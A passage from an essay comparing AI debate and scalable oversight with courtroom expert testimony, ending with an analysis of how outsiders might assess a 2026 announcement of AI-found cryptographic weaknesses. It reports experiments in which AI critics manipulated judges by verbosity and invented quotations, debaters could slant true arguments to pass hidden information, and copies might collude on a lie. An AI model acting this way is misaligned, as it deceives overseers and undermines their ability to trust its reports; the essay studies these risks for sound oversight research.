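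But the critic also learned to manipulate the judge. With no length limit, it wrote at length and won almost every time, so the researchers limited it to 150 words or fewer. The limit worked, but it left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. With an even weaker judge, the critic invented quotations from the solutions it was criticising, and the judge often believed them.

Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws, but they ended up behaving just like critics told to attack, because both earned rewards only when the judge rejected a solution. English courts also rely on an instruction when they tell experts to put the court before the client, and adversarial allegiance is a reason to doubt that this is enough.

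Kenton and colleagues caution that these results come from mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong. Companies most need help with supervision when nobody can look up the answer, such as when judging a research plan. In such cases, a judge may find it much harder to recognise a persuasive but bad argument.

A debate can also mislead a judge who reaches the right verdict, so accurate verdicts are not enough to show that a debate was harmless. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, note that a debater with several true arguments can choose among them for reasons of its own. For example, if two sound objections would each defeat a proposed bridge design, and one also made a particular steel company look careless, a system that favoured a rival company could always pick that one. In the paper's mathematical model, a debater can slant each statement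 slightly without hurting its chance of winning, and the information it passes to the judge this way adds up over the rounds.

### Which courtroom devices carry over

Judges who apply *Frye* rely on an independent field that has examined the expert's method. There may be no such field for an AI system that knows more than any specialist. Other AI models could fill that role, but if they learned from much the same data, they are dependent experts, and their agreement adds little. Developers can at least measure the dependence by giving two models thousands of questions with known answers and counting how often both make the same mistake, which courts have no practical way to do with two engineers.

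Track records are easier to get for AI than for human witnesses, because a developer can test a model and its judge on any number of solved problems. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking, before using debate, whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. But supervision matters most for questions that nobody has solved, and a good record on programming puzzles may not carry over to them. Goldman's novice faces the same difficulty with questions whose answers never become public.

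The neutral expert is harder to reproduce. The critic in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues comes closest, because it was free to agree with the answer it was reviewing. Training could remove that neutrality, as it did when Kenton and colleagues rewarded their critic only for rejections. Rewarding a critic for being right requires someone to know the right answer. Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding a critic for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, but it learned only slowly.

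A witness who lies risks prosecution and the loss of a career. Irving and colleagues would have an AI debater lose reward for any misleading statement that its opponent exposes to the judge. Training can apply this penalty thousands of times, which should make it a stronger deterrent than a small chance of prosecution. But it punishes only the lies that the judge recognises, and teaches the system that lies the judge misses are rewarded. A simple program could detect some lies without any judgement by comparing every quotation with the original text, and would have caught the critic that made up quotations.

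In court, a rich party can hire a better expert than a poor one, a problem that courts have never solved. Using copies of one model as opponents solves it because both sides have the same abilities. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater read the other's internal computations, which would make an intentional lie easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute. But copies share blind spots, so neither may notice a mistake that both would make. The models tested by Elasky and colleagues were better at checking answers than at producing them. They solved 60 to 74 per cent of the problems themselves but correctly judged 76 to 91 per cent of proposed answers. A copy can therefore catch some errors it would have made itself, which makes shared blind spots a less serious problem.

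Debaters that are copies of the same model might also collude. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but rejected this because the two could then agree on the same lie and share the reward. Making one side's gain the other's loss removes that incentive, as long as the training works as intended.

Courts normally try a case once, whereas developers can run a debate as often as they like and swap the order of the speakers, as Carro and colleagues did. Repetition averages out chance errors but not a bias that recurs every time. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight verdicts on every solution, and the model still learned to fool the judge when it had no critic. Repetition can even make matters worse during training, because a model that debates thousands of times before the same judge can learn what persuades that judge. Courts keep lawyers from practising on the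 same jurors in this way, with little extra effort, by calling new jurors for each case. Developers could do the same by changing the judges during training.

### A finding that outsiders cannot check

On 5 December 2026, after telling the US government, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said that the weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics, were not an immediate threat to the public, and did not affect the new US "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand attack by quantum computers.

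The government had already issued two notices about the discoveries on 2 December, which The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares. In one, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the agency alone called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. They are logically compatible, since a threat can be significant without being immediate, but the public could not tell which notice to act on. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reported that the conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

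Outsiders are in much the same position as jurors listening to experts, except that these experts have not explained their reasons. Outsiders can still use some of Goldman's other evidence. Two competing companies report similar findings, which would be strong evidence if they worked independently. But the only public evidence that they did is a statement they wrote together. Both also have an interest in appearing to have powerful models but not dangerous ones.

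Anthropic's and OpenAI's actions are better evidence than their assurances. Both companies now plan to switch their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Few companies would rush such a task for publicity. Government specialists also take the findings seriously. In the 2 December announcement that both companies cite, the National Security Agency advised an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, although the government had learned of the weaknesses from the companies. This is good reason to believe that the weaknesses exist, but much weaker evidence of how serious they are.

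Here, an audience cannot infer from unpublished methods that the evidence is unfavourable, because publishing them could help attackers whether the weakness is small or large. In models of disclosure, by contrast, the audience should assume that a party hides evidence because it is unfavourable.

The companies could prove part of their claim without revealing their methods. If they can break an algorithm outright, an examiner could encrypt a secret message with it and ask them to read the message, a test anyone could understand. If the weakness only reduces the computation an attack needs, and the attack is still impractical, they could demonstrate it on a shorter key. But no such test can prove their reassurance that the discoveries leave the post-quantum standards untouched. Failing to break a standard does not show that nobody can, and only people who have seen the companies' methods can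 judge whether those methods might extend to it.

Debate could help an official who has to decide how urgent the threat is. One AI system could argue that an attack is practical and another that it is not, until they reached a calculation the official could check. But the official could not publish the transcript, since it might contain the method the companies want to keep secret. The New Jersey court faced a smaller version of this problem when it let defence experts read TrueAllele's source code in confidence. The government could similarly let independent cryptographers examine the findings in confidence, then publish how many of them agree with the companies' assurances and what the others dispute.
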